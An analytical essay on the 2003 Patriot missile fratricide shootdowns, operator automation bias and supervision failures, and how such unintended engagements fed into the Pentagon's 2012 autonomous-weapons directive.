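| CNA | White's jet, misclassified as a ballistic missile | An order to switch the launchers on, after which automatic mode fired |
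| Lewis | White's jet, misclassified as a ballistic missile | The operator approved the system's recommendation |

The automatic launch is better supported. Hawley studied the incidents for the Army, and his account of the launch matches CNA's detailed reconstruction. Lewis's later version is a few lines long, given as an example of overconfidence in military systems. Central Command's version may be a less precise description of the same event, because with the batteries in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers had the same effect as an order to fire. A person gave the last command before the launch but probably did not mean it as a decision to shoot.

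The disagreement over the radar track is harder to settle. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests how interference could have created a missile that did not exist. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If two similar radars are tracking one aircraft, the first may pick up an echo of the second one's pulse and treat it as its own. It then displays a "ghost" at the wrong distance. Put into words, his formula is:

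*error in distance = ½ × (speed of light × time between the two radars' pulses + difference between their distances to the aircraft)*

Suppose both radars are equally far from the aircraft and one sends its pulse 100 microseconds after the other. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so the ghost appears 15 kilometres from the aircraft. If the gap between the pulses then grows by 10 microseconds per second, the ghost moves at 1.5 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of a short-range ballistic missile. These figures are invented, but they show how an ordinary jet could produce a track that moves like a missile.

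If White's own jet produced the ghost track, Hawley and CNA could both be partly right, because the track would have been false but would still have come from a real aircraft. Operators treated the second battery's report as confirmation of the first, but it would have been weak confirmation, since interference between the radars could produce false tracks at both batteries. Postol called the idea a guess, and Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a missile.

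An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to order the missile to abort. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board's task force met from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Patriot's manufacturer. It warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

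One problem was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". This did not surprise the task force, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises, but it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Another problem was that the major air-defence systems, including Patriot, Aegis and the E-3, did not routinely share and combine their data. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and that link was sometimes weak. The battery that shot down the Tornado was in that position, and the failure to use the E-3's identification of the two F/A-18s was of the same kind.

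The remaining shortfall was how the Army operated Patriot. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. The task force accepted that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but judged it poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

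The F/A-18 shootdown supports the call for more operator control better than the Tornado shootdown does. A Patriot crew apparently did decide to fire on the Tornado, with about a minute to think, but lacked the information to recognise the mistake. CNA finds that there were also several opportunities to prevent the loss of the F/A-18 well before the launch. For instance, planners had decided against return corridors, and those involved did not tell higher headquarters, which might have known more, that they were about to engage. The British inquiry had also criticised the routing of aircraft, so all three studies found problems unrelated to Patriot's software.

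### Why a tiny error rate was not small enough

The task force's figures give a real case of Scharre's point that a very low error rate may not be enough. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the campaign, and there were about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had observed every flight once, the number of observations would have been:

*41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000*

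The Defense Science Board likewise put the possible observations in the millions. If each observation has a chance *p* of leading to a wrong shot, the expected number of shootdowns over *N* observations is *Np*, and the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Chance of a wrong shot per observation | Expected shootdowns | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24.6 | Almost 100% |
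| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

Two shootdowns in 2.46 million observations is a rate of about 1 in 1.2 million. The true rate was probably higher, because many flights never came near most of the batteries. If only a tenth of the possible encounters took place, the rate was about 1 in 123,000. The calculation also oversimplifies by treating each encounter as independent. A jet with a dead transponder, for example, is at risk from every battery it passes.

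Even so, testing could hardly have shown that the system was safe enough. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in a million, a tester needs about three million consecutive encounters without a wrong shot, far more than any peacetime exercise provides.

The same figures affect how far an operator should believe a missile warning. Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the campaign, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one. Assume that the software recognises every real missile but also mislabels a small share of friendly flights. Then:

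*share of warnings that are real = enemy missiles ÷ (enemy missiles + friendly flights × chance of a false label)*

Suppose the software mislabels one friendly flight in 1,000. It would produce 41 false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so only 18% of its warnings would be correct. If it mislabelled one flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false warnings, and 69% of all warnings would be correct. If the enemy instead fired 1,000 missiles and the software mislabelled one flight in 1,000, there would still be 41 false warnings, but 96% of all warnings would be correct.

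Operators would therefore have been right to trust the system in the war the Army had trained them for. Trusting it was much more dangerous in Iraq, although the software was no worse. The problem may have been even greater for the anti-radiation missile warning that led to the Tornado's loss. Neither the British summary nor the task force's mentions Iraq firing any such missiles, and if it fired none, every warning of one was false.

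### The missiles Patriot stopped

The Defense Science Board task force called Patriot's missile defence, the job for which the Army had sent it, "a substantial success". It found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the task force judged the ninth a probable one. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

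The improved PAC-2, an older missile that explodes near its target, destroyed most of the nine targets. Crews fired four PAC-3s to destroy two of the nine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

The Iraqi ballistic missiles of 2003 were easier targets than the Scuds of 1991. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who noted that Patriot faced only slower Iraqi missiles, the Ababil-100 and al-Samoud-2, and could not handle low-flying cruise missiles. The task force agreed that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as Scuds had. But it still thought them fairly demanding targets, because they had a short range and crews were trying to hit them at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads.

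Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign (18%) were against friendly aircraft, a loss of one aircraft per about 20,000 flights. The first figure is more useful for judging how far to trust a decision to fire, and the second for judging the danger to a pilot on a single flight. Neither can be compared directly with the number of lives the nine intercepts saved, because nobody knows where the missiles would have landed or what damage they would have done.

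The Tornado's crew died because a battery mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and fired to defend itself. None of the nine successful intercepts was against that kind of weapon, so the Army could have used much tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles without losing any of those intercepts. The F/A-18 loss would have been harder to prevent without putting intercepts at risk, because the automatic mode that fired on it was the one meant for ballistic missiles.

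After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting permission was often impractical against ballistic missiles. The batteries did not fire again during the campaign, and by luck they had no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

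## Why do supervisors fail to stop a wrong engagement?

In 2003 Patriot crews could have stopped both shootdowns but did not. The following year Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air-defence school, asked in an email how to make a crew vigilant at the right time. He described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached Hawley, who then led the Army's effort to improve vigilance among Patriot operators.

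A supervisor can stop a wrong engagement only if they are paying attention, are willing to doubt the machine, know enough to find its mistake, have the evidence on the screen, and act before the weapon fires.

### Attention and trust

Automation gives operators less to do moment to moment but often more to monitor, because a complex system has more parts to check. Hawley describes monitoring as hard, stressful mental work. People do it badly over long periods when nothing unusual happens, and he considers it unrealistic to expect otherwise.

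A supervisor who does notice a problem must first work out where a track came from and how it has behaved, which an operator who had handled the engagement throughout would already know. Hawley cites considerable evidence that supervisors are slower than active operators both to notice problems and to take over. He reads Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to understand a situation that the machine had been managing.

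Automation bias is a separate problem, because an alert operator can still believe a wrong label. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), distinguishes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, as the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently did. In an error of omission, the more natural failure in automatic mode, a person does nothing because the machine has given no warning.

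Hawley found that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and taught its crews to do the same. He wants crews to learn from experience when to rely on the system and when to double-check it.

### Skill, displays and time

Doubting the machine helps little if the operator cannot tell whether it is wrong. Hawley calls it a common myth that more automation reduces the need for human expertise. To overrule Patriot's software, an operator has to understand how it classifies tracks and where it tends to go wrong, which is harder to learn than a sequence of button presses. Yet after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

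The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. Courses aimed to certify crews quickly, and instructors judged them by whether they followed procedures correctly. In Hawley's view, this made the operators brittle in the same way as the software, which would make them a poor backup in the situations where it failed.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He says that air-defence systems had been required to have "positive human control" for about 20 years, but that nobody had clearly defined the term and officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console.

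The operator also has to see evidence of a mistake. A symbol that marks a track as a missile does not by itself show how close the software came to choosing a different label. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Defense Science Board counted Patriot's displays among the sources of the 2003 incidents. The Army has since taught trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track, but this helps only a crew that already has some doubt.

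Adding information to the screen can make a situation harder to understand. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. The computer was warning them of the stall, but with so many other alerts they had great difficulty working out what was happening.

Even a skilled and sceptical supervisor can have too little time to stop a wrong engagement, as the Phalanx arithmetic showed, and a hurried operator has a strong reason to accept a ready-made answer. But lack of time does not fully explain the events of 2003. The Tornado's path would probably have revealed the mistake if the crew had used more of the minute it had. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 most needed to use the time before the alarm, when, CNA reports, the operator was not monitoring the available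 information, which included the jets' identification as friendly. CNA also reports that the operator did not examine the track before ordering the launchers on.

### How far Hawley's account goes

Hawley's account is personal, and he gives no figures for how often crews missed the system's errors. In its favour, he had set out the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper, and he says a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. He cautions that people in his field can predict the kinds of error a system will produce, but are very weak at predicting how many there will be or when.

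The Army accepted part of Hawley's diagnosis. After 2003 it acknowledged that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like the shootdowns in its training. But Hawley judged that by 2017 the courses were still too short, and that routine reassignments still took operators away from the job before they became expert. Tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events did not go as scripted.

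Hawley's standard is what researchers call a high-reliability organisation, such as an air traffic control centre, a nuclear submarine or an aircraft carrier's flight deck. People in these organisations stay wary during routine work and look for small errors before they grow. Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003, and he thought they still did not in 2017.

### Patriot and Aegis crews compared

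Patriot and Aegis have very similar automatic functions, so comparing their crews can show how the organisation around a weapon affects its supervision. Kahn and colleagues describe an Army that relied more on the machine than the Navy did. The Army made automatic engagement the default and drilled its crews to trust it. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

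The Navy also taught its crews to suspect their equipment. A 1991 training manual warns that the IFF system may be faulty and tells crews that get no reply to send as many aircraft as possible to investigate the contact. The manual also describes combat systems training as never-ending. This fits the way Aegis crews write and test their own firing rules, whereas Patriot crews worked mostly with criteria that engineers had written.

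However, the same manual says that if time is short and a contact does not send the correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that distrusts its equipment can therefore still be quick to shoot. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, so it is weak evidence of how that ship's crew had learned to work.

The comparison shows that services can supervise similar automation in very different ways. It is much less clear whether the Navy's approach leads to fewer wrong engagements. The Navy's one fatal mistake killed far more people than the Army's two, and Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for either service.

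### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports cover the cases in which supervision failed. An experiment can also count the cases in which people caught the mistake.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy from a few features, such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

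In most test rounds, participants then received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right. Participants could keep their first answer or switch.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, the modelled rate at which people switched their answers after AI advice was 20% among those with the least background in AI. It rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overrate it and that those who know more are better at judging when to rely on it.

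The data do not fully support that reading. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, since much of the advice was correct. Participants averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would score about 50%, so they had good reason to take advice. The measure of background covered general exposure to AI, such as coding experience and the use of certain apps, so it cannot show where on the curve a Patriot crew would fall.

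In the later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) counted errors directly. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future Army officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check that advice against the picture.

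| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a modelled share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI. The researchers suggest that military education and training explain the gap, but they did not test this.

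The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. In air defence, rejecting a correct warning could let a missile through. The measure is rough, though, because a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

Supervisors with even the cadets' error rate could approve several wrong shots in a large air campaign. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a battery's software produces 41 false missile warnings. A supervisor who accepted 8.3% of them would approve about three wrong shots, and one who accepted 18.2% would approve about seven. A supervisor who always trusted the system would approve all 41. A real crew might do worse than the cadets, because it cannot check a radar track against a picture of the aircraft.

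The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. The Army had assured its Patriot crews that their system was reliable, and people who adjust their trust to official assurances will make mistakes when those assurances are wrong. The researchers also note that if standard procedures tell staff to trust a system too much, errors can follow even when the individual operator is not biased.

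Neither experiment provides much evidence about automatic mode. Participants always received advice before they could change an answer, so they could not make an error of omission. The test therefore resembles semi-automatic mode. It also provides no evidence about vigilance, since the cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes and nobody's life depended on the answers. West Point cadets are not trained air-defence crews, and years of drill on one system could make a crew better or worse than the cadets. The two surveys also took place three years apart, and the public's experience of AI may have changed in that time.

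### Has human control become meaningless?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that human control over particular targeting decisions has become increasingly meaningless. They base this on a catalogue of 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and a closer study of several accidents. They say that operators cannot properly deliberate about a target because the systems are too fast and complex, and that decades of small upgrades have left less and less for a person to decide. They think this practice has created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role is acceptable.

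Bode and Watts argue that operators have meaningful control only if they know how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation well enough, and can question the machine's choice. Hawley's description of the Patriot crews suggests that they fell well short of this. Bode and Watts also object to the verdict of "human error" that often follows an accident. They think it is easier to blame an imperfect person than to examine a design that gives people impossible jobs. Their objection applies well to the reprimand that an Army board proposed for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case.

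Several short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target. This is the main evidence offered that supervisors have too little time to deliberate, but it measures how fast the machine can react, not how long the supervisor has. If the radar detects a target far away, a machine that reacts faster can wait longer before it must fire, which gives the supervisor more time if the designers make the machine wait. If the target is already close when detected, the six seconds do limit the supervisor's time.

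The catalogue also records what systems can do rather than how crews use them. Some of its sources are manufacturers' marketing material, and Bode and Watts could not see the rules of engagement. They acknowledge that a force may own a system with an automatic mode and not use that mode. To show that control has declined, they would need evidence of how crews operated the same systems at different dates. Some upgrades also seem to have helped operators. According to the manufacturer, an infrared camera on the French Crotale system lets the operator see whether a radar blip is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

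Their claim is therefore well supported for some engagements, such as the F/A-18 shootdown, but not as a general trend. It also leaves open whether people would perform better if fewer tasks were automated.

### The USS Vincennes

People who doubt that human control prevents wrong engagements often cite the USS Vincennes, because its crew killed 290 people even though no weapon fired automatically. The Navy had loosened its rules of engagement after the attack on the USS Stark in 1987. On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the radar at 10.47, and the captain decided to fire at 10.51.

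In those four minutes the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending. It was climbing, and Aegis displayed this correctly, but the officer in charge of air defence did not check. The ship sent several warnings to the airliner, and the crew took its silence as a sign of hostile intent. Later reports suggest that the pilot was probably not listening to the channels the ship used.

Kahn and colleagues at CSET say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. But the Pentagon's inquiry, which Bode and Watts cite, found that Aegis could not determine types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. The inquiry is probably more reliable on what the equipment could do. In both accounts, the ship's computer had better information than the captain.

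However, the case is a poor example of people failing without automation. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131, which another ship, the USS Sides, was using for the same aircraft. The captain did not know about the change. Track 4474 was now a Navy A-6 coming in to land on a carrier, so anyone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that really was descending. After the disaster, a seven-year research project led the Navy to redesign parts of the Aegis displays.

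The Sides had no Aegis system but shared the same radar data. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft had not behaved like a fighter, and its specialists recognised the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched. So people could reach the right answer from the same information. But the Vincennes was in a gun battle, and Pentagon investigators thought stress had probably contributed significantly to its crew's mistakes. The ship was also the first Aegis cruiser to operate in combat, and some of its senior staff were reportedly uncomfortable with the computerised work.

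The disaster shows that requiring a human order to fire is not enough to protect an airliner. Nobody can say whether Aegis would have done better in an automatic mode, because that would have depended on the rules the same crew had loaded.

### Judging weapons by their mistakes

Lewis gives better examples of purely human error in the CNA paper. Fratricide accounted for 19 of the 109 US casualties (17%) in the major fighting in Iraq in 2003, and most of the incidents he describes did not involve an automatic weapon.

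In February 2010 a drone crew in Afghanistan watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours and took them for enemy forces. Analysts studying the video reported that children were present, but the report never reached the troops on the ground responsible for the decision to attack. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. Those involved had far more time than any Patriot crew, but as with the F/A-18, the right information did not reach the person who needed it.

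Lewis proposes that governments judge autonomous weapons by how often they cause unintended engagements (he calls them "inadvertent") compared with other weapons, instead of by how much human control they allow. If an autonomous weapon had a lower rate, using it might even count as one of the precautions that the law of war requires to protect civilians.

To reduce the rate, he recommends a "safety net" of several layers, because any one of them may fail:

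- Targeting practices, such as planning that allows for civilians and checks for possible misidentification.
- Policy that gives officials oversight of how the military buys and uses the weapons.
- New methods of testing for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.
- Attention to context, so that forces first use autonomous weapons where there are few civilians, such as under water.

His best evidence for this approach comes from Afghanistan. From 2009, commanders there made some decisions earlier, when people had more time. They studied what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and they positioned troops so they would be less likely to need artillery or air strikes. Civilian casualties caused by international forces fell over time, with no apparent harm to the missions. Several changes happened together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

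Lewis also warns against judging a weapon by its hardware. Drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. He attributes this partly to a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and partly to forces relaxing their procedures because they believed the drone itself was precise.

The argument is convincing against the view that having a person fire the weapon is enough. It also fits Patriot, since better air routes and shared tracking could have saved the F/A-18 in either firing mode. But the supervisor's abilities still matter. Lewis himself accepts that automation early in the process can lead operators to trust a result without question, and he wants design and training to prevent this. Hawley recommends much the same.

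Air defences make mistakes too rarely for a peacetime exercise to give a reliable count. Officials who must approve a system before a war could instead measure how often a crew catches false tracks that instructors have planted in an exercise. This would test the supervisor as well as the software, and it would put no pilot at risk.

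## How did the risk become a matter for Pentagon-wide policy by 2012?

After 2003 the Army treated the Patriot shootdowns as a problem with one weapon and its crews. By the end of 2012, reducing the risk of unintended engagements was a stated purpose of a policy for the whole Department of Defense. In the years between, the department acquired thousands of drones and ground robots. The official documents preceding the policy are mostly about those machines, and Patriot appears in them late and briefly.

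### The Army's response

General Vane's email about boredom and panic led to a study by the Army Research Laboratory. He wanted to know what had gone wrong and how the Army could prevent it from happening again. According to Hawley's summary, the Army had never come to terms with how different supervising a nearly autonomous weapon is from operating one by hand. That finding could apply to any weapon that fires by itself under human supervision.

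However, the Army changed only Patriot's procedures and training, and it mostly added the new lessons to its old courses. By 2017 it had still not adopted the new approach to training that researchers had recommended. The wartime limits on firing also remained in 2017, when the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot. This requirement gives friendly aircraft some protection from a software error but does not correct the error.

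The narrow response is understandable because the Army was investigating accidents with its own weapon, and its air-defence school had no authority over Navy ships or Air Force drones. A broader rule required "positive human control", but Hawley says it had little effect on how anyone developed or used air defences.

### Drones and ground robots

The wider concern began with a different Army project. Future Combat Systems was a programme to build a family of networked vehicles, some of them without crews. Its board asked whether the right procedures existed to keep armed unmanned systems safe on a battlefield that several services shared. Schaeffer (2006), in *Unmanned Systems*, a briefing by the Pentagon's director of systems engineering, took up the question and gave these figures for the department's holdings:

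| Year | Unmanned aircraft | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 167 | 15 |
| 2004 | 727 | 162 |
| 2006 | 2,962 | About 4,000 |

Few of these machines were weapons. Of the 2,962 aircraft, 2,570 weighed less than 10 pounds, and only 76 were Predators, the drones best known for carrying missiles. Many of the ground robots were for bomb disposal or scouting.

A Pentagon safety task force that Schaeffer chaired had looked into the board's question and found "no central leadership" on unmanned systems. The hazards it listed included accidental firing and difficulty recognising friendly troops and civilians. It also considered what might happen if a machine lost contact with its operator, or if an enemy impersonated the operator. But it did not want peacetime safety measures to be too constraining in war. Schaeffer's slides do not mention Patriot.

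The following year, engineers from the services, NASA, industry and universities produced the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). They wrote of an "authorized entity" rather than an operator controlling a machine, because they expected that people might hand over control completely. The guide warned that a weapon without direct human control might strike a target that was no longer hostile, where a person could have noticed the change and held fire. This is close to what the Directive later called an unintended engagement.

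But the department only encouraged programme managers to use the guide, and the engineers worded its principles to influence designs without dictating them. The guide also left out missiles and rockets, although its definition of an unmanned system was loose enough to include some crewed systems with an autonomous mode.

Meanwhile the Department of Defense was planning for more autonomy. Its 2007–2032 roadmap for unmanned systems reported strong demand from commanders, who wanted the machines for tasks such as finding mines and marking targets. The *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* went further and called for technologies and policies that would make them more autonomous. Planners hoped to need fewer staff, rely less on constant high-speed communications and make decisions faster, but said any increase in autonomy had to take account of policy and public opinion.

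### The Defense Science Board's 2012 report

In 2012 the Pentagon's advisers connected the plans for unmanned systems with the history of Patriot. The department had asked a new Defense Science Board task force to look for ways to use autonomy "more aggressively". The task force's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), concluded that the services were using too little autonomy. Some drones lacked proven, available functions such as automatic landing and route planning.

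The task force blamed this partly on mistaken fears of computers taking uncontrolled action. It wrote that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", which is a much weaker claim than saying an operator can stop each engagement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) highlighted the same reassurance and explained that by "autonomy" the board meant automating particular functions within programmed limits.

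However, the task force also identified good reasons for operators' distrust. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had created urgent demand, so the services sent prototypes into combat, and no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before being fielded. Troops often first learned to use the machines in combat. Training a Predator crew member for the same position took the Air Force ten months and the Army three.

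The task force's explanation of how automation goes wrong resembles Hawley's. Designers have to choose between software that is very precise in expected situations and software that copes better with surprises. If they choose precision without considering what they are giving up, the system becomes brittle. The task force thought such unexamined choices could cause avoidable collateral damage and failures that investigators would attribute to "human error". It added that more autonomous platforms had brought new ways to fail, which had already contributed to friendly-fire deaths. Its footnotes for that sentence include a 2012 paper on Patriot by Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares.

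That footnote shows that senior advisers had linked Patriot to the wider question of autonomy before the Directive appeared. But the task force mainly recommended better design, testing and training, so the Directive's system of senior approval probably came from elsewhere. The board released its report only about three months before the Directive, when drafting was probably well advanced. But the task force had finished gathering information in October 2011, so the Directive's drafters may have known of its conclusions earlier.

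### The working group

Paul Scharre, then a civilian policy analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led the working group that drafted the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). He had been involved in debates about lethal autonomy since 2008. The Pentagon's policy office was responsible for the text, and Ashton Carter, the Deputy Secretary, signed the directive. It is unclear who first asked for a policy.

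The uncertainty that the group tried to end was largely about which uses of autonomy were allowed. In *Army of None*, Scharre presents the policy as a message to weapon developers. They had what he calls a "green light" to use autonomy under the normal rules in ways that were already common, including in supervised defences such as Aegis. Anything new got a "yellow light", meaning that senior officials had to review it.

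Robert Work, who became Deputy Secretary in 2014, also thinks the Directive mainly described what the department was already doing. He told C4ISRNET, for *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*, that one of the Directive's categories fitted only one weapon then in service, a decoy that jams enemy radar. Scharre told the same outlet that the Directive provides a process for reviewing weapons but does not settle how much control the department wants people to keep.

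Even what the policy allowed remained confusing. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a person to authorise an engagement at some point. He was wrong, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The Directive does not name any accident, so it is hard to know which ones its drafters had in mind. Patriot is the obvious candidate, but the clearest statements linking it to autonomy policy came later. In a preface to Hawley's 2017 paper, Scharre called the lessons of Patriot "vital" for understanding the human role in automated weapons, but he did not say that his group had relied on them. His argument about damage potential, which CNAS published in 2016, may also reflect what he learned after leaving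 the Pentagon.

Hall, an analyst on the Joint Staff, makes a similar connection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), arguing that the record of defensive systems that use lethal force autonomously showed a need for safeguards against fratricide, civilian deaths and unintended escalation. This is a good reason for a policy like the Directive, but it doesn't show why officials adopted one in 2012. The Patriot accidents were well known and Pentagon advisers were citing them that year, so they probably influenced the drafters. The public record described here does not include the documents that would confirm this, such as the group's minutes or early drafts.

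The Directive's wording may help explain why the group chose unintended engagements as its subject. The 2012 text was meant to set policy and assign responsibilities, and to provide guidelines that would "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The 2007 safety guide had described its task in almost the same way, as reducing the probability of accidents, their consequences, or both. Safety engineers often define risk like this, so the drafters may not have borrowed from the guide. But the similarity suggests that they thought of a weapon hitting the wrong target as a kind of accident, which designers and testers could make less likely.

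The term "unintended engagement" covers mistaken attacks on friendly pilots, civilians and neutral ships, and Pentagon officials wanted to prevent all of these. They could therefore agree on that goal before settling whether a machine should ever be allowed to kill without a human decision.

### Was the risk increasing?

A general policy was easier to justify if the danger was growing. A simple formula helps to separate the reasons why it might have been:

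*expected wrong engagements = armed systems in use × encounters per system × chance of a wrong shot per encounter*

Buying more weapons and giving them broader tasks both create more chances for a wrong shot, because more weapons are in use and each comes across more things it could hit. Complex software can make a wrong shot more likely, and so can faster combat, which leaves less time to stop one. But if a force doubles its number of armed robots and halves the chance of a wrong shot, the expected number of wrong shots stays the same.

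Schaeffer's figures are a poor measure of this risk, although the growth in unmanned systems was well documented. Hand-launched camera drones were unarmed, and people remotely controlled the drones that were armed. Officials would have needed separate figures for systems such as Patriot and Phalanx to show that the number of supervised autonomous weapons was growing.

There was better evidence that software was becoming a problem. The Defense Science Board's task force explained that testers were used to checking a system against each of its requirements in turn, but autonomous software may respond to a complex environment in more ways than they can list beforehand. This engineering argument was sound, and Patriot's brittle software had caused deaths. But Patriot's automatic mode dated from the 1980s, so its failures did not show that newer software was worse. Hawley also says that operational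 tests between the two Iraq wars had produced some of the same kinds of incidents as those of 2003 and that the Army had not acted on them, so testing was not the only weakness.

The case for wider tasks rested mostly on forecasts. Pentagon planners acknowledged in their 2011 roadmap that unmanned systems still involved a lot of human interaction. The Defense Science Board's task force thought the United States might one day need autonomous ground robots to fight an enemy's robots, and called this difficult but realistic. Years after the Directive came out, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, told Scharre that the department had not yet had a weapon autonomous enough to need the new senior review.

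The evidence that combat was getting faster was the weakest. Fast missiles were not a new problem, having been the reason for automatic modes since the 1970s. Planners wrote in 2011 about shortening decision times, but as a goal. The department's recent experience with drones was mostly in what the Defense Science Board's task force called "benign threat environments", where American aircraft controlled the sky. A war against a stronger enemy might well be faster, but Iraq and Afghanistan provided little evidence about how such a war would go.

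Officials in 2012 therefore had good reason to expect the risk to grow, but little evidence that wrong engagements were already becoming more common. That was still a reasonable basis for a policy, because the department had just spent a decade sending machines into combat before working out the testing and training, and a weapon's design is easier to correct before thousands are in use.

### A rival view in the same week

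On 19 November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued the Directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. *Losing Humanity* called for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist under the report's definition. Its publication cannot have prompted the policy, because two days is too short a time to draft and approve a Pentagon directive.

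The organisations compared the two documents the following year in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*. They welcomed the Directive as the first such policy by any country and called it "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, though one that could be waived. Scharre instead reads the Directive as a review process that does not prohibit any lethal autonomous weapon.

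The two documents start from different problems. The Pentagon's concern with unintended engagements puts the focus on causes that engineers and trainers can address, such as jamming, coding errors and confusing controls. It also includes friendly fire, and it applies to weapons whether or not a person is closely involved.

Human Rights Watch's concerns went beyond unintended engagements. It thought an autonomous weapon would raise moral and legal problems even if it worked perfectly and killed exactly the people its commander wanted dead. It also warned that voluntary restraint by the United States might not survive if other countries began to use these weapons, and it wanted a treaty to prevent an arms race. The Defense Science Board's task force, which noted that more than 50 countries had bought surveillance drones, recommended preparing to fight enemies who used autonomous systems.

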